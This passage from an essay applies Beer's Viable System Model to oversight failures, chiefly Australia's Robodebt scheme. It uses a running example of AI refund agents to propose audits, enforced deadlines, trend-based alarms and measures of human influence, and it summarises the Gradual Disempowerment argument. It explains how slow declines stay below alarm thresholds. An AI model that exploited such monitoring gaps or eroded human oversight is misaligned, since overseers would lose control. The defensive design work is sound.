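Disagreement about aims also makes the model hard to use. Beckford cites the view of two systems theorists, Robert Flood and Michael Jackson, that it suits organisations that are complex but broadly agree on their goals. Chile lacked that agreement, since only about 37 per cent of voters had supported Allende. Companies may lack it too. Between 1973 and 1982, Beer made twelve visits or other interventions at a life insurance company. Some of its top managers had risen through sales and thought its business was selling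 insurance, while others had come from investment and thought its business was investing money. Beer urged them to write a joint statement of purpose. Without one, he thought, they were like an army digging trenches and blowing bugles before its generals had agreed on the reason for the war. By the end of the third intervention they still had no complete model of the company.

This dispute continued after Beer's death. In *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, Espinosa (2025) defends the model against Jackson's criticism that it cannot deal with social and political issues, but notes that Jackson has become more supportive of it.

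### Robodebt

For years, an Australian government department received warnings about the scheme now known as Robodebt, but the scheme continued. From July 2015 to November 2019, it billed welfare recipients for supposed overpayments. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* (2023) reported that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

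The error was in how the scheme calculated income. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had figures for the whole year. The scheme divided each person's yearly income evenly among the fortnights and issued debt notices automatically. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have claimed too much.

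| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2014 | Lawyers advise the Department of Social Services that averaging does not accord with legislation |
| July 2015 | The scheme begins |
| From 2016 | A tribunal rejects debts based on averaging |
| 8 March 2017 | Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal, gives the first of five rulings that the scheme is unlawful |
| September 2017 | Carney gives the fifth ruling, and the cabinet declines to renew his appointment |
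| November 2019 | The scheme ends |
| July 2023 | A royal commission reports |

According to LSJ, a legal journal, the commissioner found no evidence that Social Services passed on the lawyers' warning at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme.

The tribunal's warnings did reach Human Services. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* (2023) reported that the royal commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that might forbid it. The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings and carried on. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), a minister in the next government, from the rival party, said the previous government could have appealed or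 changed the policy but had pretended the decisions were not happening.

One explanation was that there was too much to read. The manager of the department's appeals branch admitted that she had not read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, which is about 33 per person. But the branch did not need to read them all to find a warning. If the 431 adverse decisions were spread evenly over the four years from 2016 to 2019, about one tribunal decision in 120 was a warning about averaging. Searching for the word "averaging" would have been the better method, but even a random sample of 360 decisions would have had a 95 per cent chance of including at least one warning.

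But finding the rulings would not have been enough, because the department felt free to reject their reasoning. Beer's time-out would not have helped either, because each ruling dealt with one person's debt. If officials corrected that debt within the time limit, nothing would go to a higher level, even though the same calculation was producing thousands more. An alarm system therefore has to count corrected faults that share a cause. In the refund operation, for example, a third successful complaint about the same rule could go straight to a person, however quickly the agents had repaid the first two customers.

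Carney told ABC News (2023) that if the department had appealed and lost, the decisions would have become public and could have halted the scheme. He thought acting on his rulings might have limited the victims to a few hundred. That estimate is probably too low, since the scheme had already run for 20 months when he gave his first ruling. But it then continued for another 32 months. The New Daily reported that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts.

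The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### A duty to act

Joyner's textbook chapter *How will we course correct?* (2025) uses Beer's model to diagnose Robodebt. System Three assumed that the automation was infallible and provided no human checks. System Four ignored complaints and press reports, and political priorities compromised System Five. The model also points to a missing audit. An inspector who compared a few dozen notices with payslips could have seen that averaging income gave wrong results.

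These diagnoses are reasonable, but they describe what people should have noticed, and the larger problem was how people responded. Beer's alarm goes up the hierarchy until it reaches somebody willing to correct the fault. In Robodebt, the fault was the policy itself, and the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recorded that the department had developed the proposal and a minister had put it forward as a budget measure. An alarm that reached the top would have reached people with a reason to keep the scheme.

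An organisation therefore needs a rule that takes effect when its leaders do nothing. If a tribunal found a practice unlawful, for example, the department could have 28 days to appeal or stop the practice for everyone. If it did neither, the practice would stop automatically, and only a named official who published the reasons could restart it. Someone outside the department would need the power to enforce this. The rule would sometimes interrupt a lawful practice, but the government could still collect a genuine debt a month later.

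The same rule could apply to AI agents. If an ombudsman upheld a complaint that judging blurred photographs more strictly was unfair to rural customers, the refund agents would stop doing so after a fixed time unless a named executive signed for the practice to continue. The deadline would have to be enforced by a program that neither the executive nor the agents could change.

Outside pressure ended Robodebt. In The Conversation's *Department of Human Services* (2023), Peter Whiteford of the Australian National University credited community activism, journalism, political scrutiny and legal aid with winning a remedy for the victims. Overseers can make such pressure more likely by telling people when an agent has decided their case, which rule it applied and where they can appeal.

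### When nobody can be held to account

Dan Davies, a British economist and writer, used Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024) to explain why people so often cannot find anyone responsible for a decision. He attributes this to "accountability sinks", in which a rule or process replaces a person's judgement. Davies holds that people are accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. For example, a passenger who loses a seat on a flight complains to a gate employee who did not make the rule and cannot change it, while the managers who made it never meet the passenger.

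An accountability sink also cuts off information. The passenger's complaint stops at the gate, so the managers do not learn what their rule does, even if nobody hides anything. A company can create such a sink by accident if it lets some agents decide refunds under a fixed policy and others answer the complaints. To avoid this, for each rule, the company can name someone with the power to change it and send that person a random sample of complaints about it in the customers' own words.

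Davies (2026), in *the go of the thing*, discusses pathological autopoiesis, another idea that Beer took up after Chile. Autopoiesis means self-creation, and the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word for the way living cells maintain themselves. It becomes pathological when one part of an organisation preserves itself at the expense of the whole, as a tumour does. A debt recovery programme could be an example if its managers defended it for the money it brought in while it stopped the welfare system from paying people correctly. The idea helps explain why an alarm can meet resistance even when no official intends harm.

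Holding individuals to account afterwards takes a long time. In September 2024, nearly five years after Robodebt ended, an inquiry found that a former secretary of the department had breached the Public Service Act 13 times, including by misrepresenting legal advice. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford*, its investigation of six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Such inquiries come too late to stop the harm they investigate, though they may make future officials more careful.

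### Change too slow to set off an alarm

Some harms set off no alarm because no single day is much worse than the one before. Suppose that an index of the refund workers' output falls by 0.1 per cent every day. An alarm goes off if a reading is more than 6 per cent below the average of the previous 30 days. Those 30 readings are 15.5 days old on average, so the latest reading is always about 1.5 per cent below their average, well within the limit. But after a year the index has fallen to

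0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.69

of its original value, a loss of 31 per cent. Even an index that fell by 0.39 per cent a day would stay inside the limit, and it would lose three-quarters of its value in a year.

Real readings also vary by chance. If their standard deviation is 2 per cent, the 6 per cent limit is about three standard deviations, and the slowly falling index will cross it about five times a year. The next reading will usually be back inside the limit, so a filter like Beer's would treat each crossing as a passing error.

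Beer's ratios offer a better test, because they compare actuality with a fixed figure for capability. Another option is to fit a straight line to all the readings since the fall began. With *n* daily readings, the uncertainty (standard error) in the line's slope is about

sigma × √(12 / n³)

It shrinks quickly as readings accumulate. The table shows when each method would detect a steady fall. For the fitted line, this is the first day the daily fall exceeds three standard errors.

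| Fall per day | Loss after a year | 6% below the 30-day average | 6% below a fixed figure | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | Day 7 | Day 7 | Day 8 |
| 0.1% | 31% | Never, except by chance | Day 62 | Day 36 |
| 0.01% | 4% | Never, except by chance | Day 619 | Day 163 |

The fixed figure stops working if overseers reset capability every month to match recent results, because the index then loses only 3 per cent between resets and never reaches the limit. Capability can also decline along with output, for example if the workers' tools gradually slow down. Productivity then stays the same, but Beer's latency ratio falls, unless someone has also lowered the potentiality figure. Overseers should keep the original figures permanently and compare each new reading with them as well as with last month's.

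Chile's Cyberstride program also checked for trends, so it might have detected the decline near its start. But a program that forecasts by extending the recent trend soon forecasts further decline. New readings then match the forecast, so the program may not issue another warning if people ignore the first.

Critics have long accused the model of favouring stability over change. Beckford rejects this because Beer wanted a dynamic stability, in which an organisation adapts to keep its balance as its surroundings change. But adaptation can itself be a problem, as with the falling index, where the 30-day average does not reveal the decline because it adapts to it.

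System Four is supposed to notice what the daily figures don't show. Someone who studied other shops, or compared this year's refunds with last year's, would see a 31 per cent fall without any statistics. Beer often found this function missing. In the 1970s he told the life insurance company that a revolution in data handling was coming and that a small box of integrated circuits might one day match each customer to a suitable policy. He said that only System Four could prepare for that, and the company did not have one.

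A decline in System Five's own influence is harder to notice. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control over their societies without any AI system seizing power. Companies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need human workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to them. Each replacement may make sense to whoever decides on it, and losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to influence the law. The paper argues that this could happen but does not measure such a decline.

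The refund operation could drift in the same way. Suppose the number of daily decisions grows by 0.1 per cent a day while people continue to read 400 of them. After a year the agents make about 288,000 decisions a day, and the share that people read has fallen from 0.2 to 0.14 per cent. Nobody decided to reduce oversight, and every audit took place as planned. Overseers could record measures of human influence at the start, such as how often people overturn an agent's recommendation, how many employees can still decide a difficult case alone, and how long the company could run without the agents. An outside body with the power to halt further automation could then compare these measures with their original values every year.

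### Whether the model can be tested

Beer's model might still be useful despite these gaps, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Beer cited his own paid consultancy and the work of students and colleagues who had applied the model in many countries. One of them, Richard Foss, found that it fitted a cell, an annual plant and a honeybee colony. Beer accepted that nobody can prove a model and that it should be judged by whether evidence could refute it. He tested his own by applying it to one new system after another, and reported that he always found the same structure.

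That is weak evidence, because an observer who looks for five functions in a surviving organisation will probably find something to match each one. A stronger test would look for organisations that lack one of the functions and see whether they fail. But Beer wrote that the existence of a system does not prove that it is effective or efficient, and gave universities and hospitals as examples. He could therefore count the failure of an organisation without System Four as confirmation, and explain its survival by saying that it was sick and would fail later.

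Defenders have treated failures similarly. Beckford suggests that the outcome in Chile may show a fault in the method of applying the model rather than in the model itself. Thomas, who is sympathetic to Beer, finds it hard to imagine an observation that could refute the model for a social organisation, because any organisation's survival depends on so many other conditions.

In *Beer's ideas*, Berrisford (2017) disputes Beer's claim that a brain and a firm share the same structure. By Ashby's standard, two machines have the same structure if relabelling the parts of one makes it identical to the other. Berrisford compares the five systems with their supposed counterparts in the nervous system and finds that their functions do not correspond. He also points out that trees and oysters survive without a central nervous system. This is a serious objection to Beer's claim to have found laws of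 viability. It matters less for the practical advice, since random inspections can work whether or not a firm resembles a brain.

Beckford tried the model in a car dealership, two other companies and a classroom, and reported failures as well as successes. But he applied it himself, and had no similar companies reorganised in other ways to compare with. Markus Schwaninger and Christine Scheef surveyed organisations more broadly in *A Test of the Viable System Model* (2016), and found support for Beer's claim that his five functions make organisations more viable. It is hard to separate cause from effect with a survey, though, because a company that is already thriving can more easily afford a planning department.

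Organisations that run AI agents can do a better experiment than Beer could, because they can run many nearly identical teams at once. In the running example, overseers could stop auditing 50 of the 100 teams, chosen at random, for three months and keep auditing the rest. They would measure errors in both groups from couriers' records and customers' complaints. Suppose that 1 per cent of decisions are normally wrong, and that this rate varies between teams with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The experiment would then have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to about 1.17 per cent. Each group would need its own shared notes, or corrections from the audited teams would spread to the others.

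If the teams without audits did just as well, that would count against Beer's claim that reports and alarms cannot replace direct inspection. Overseers should write down in advance what result would change their minds, so that they cannot explain away a failure afterwards. They would also learn from the experiment how much their audits help.
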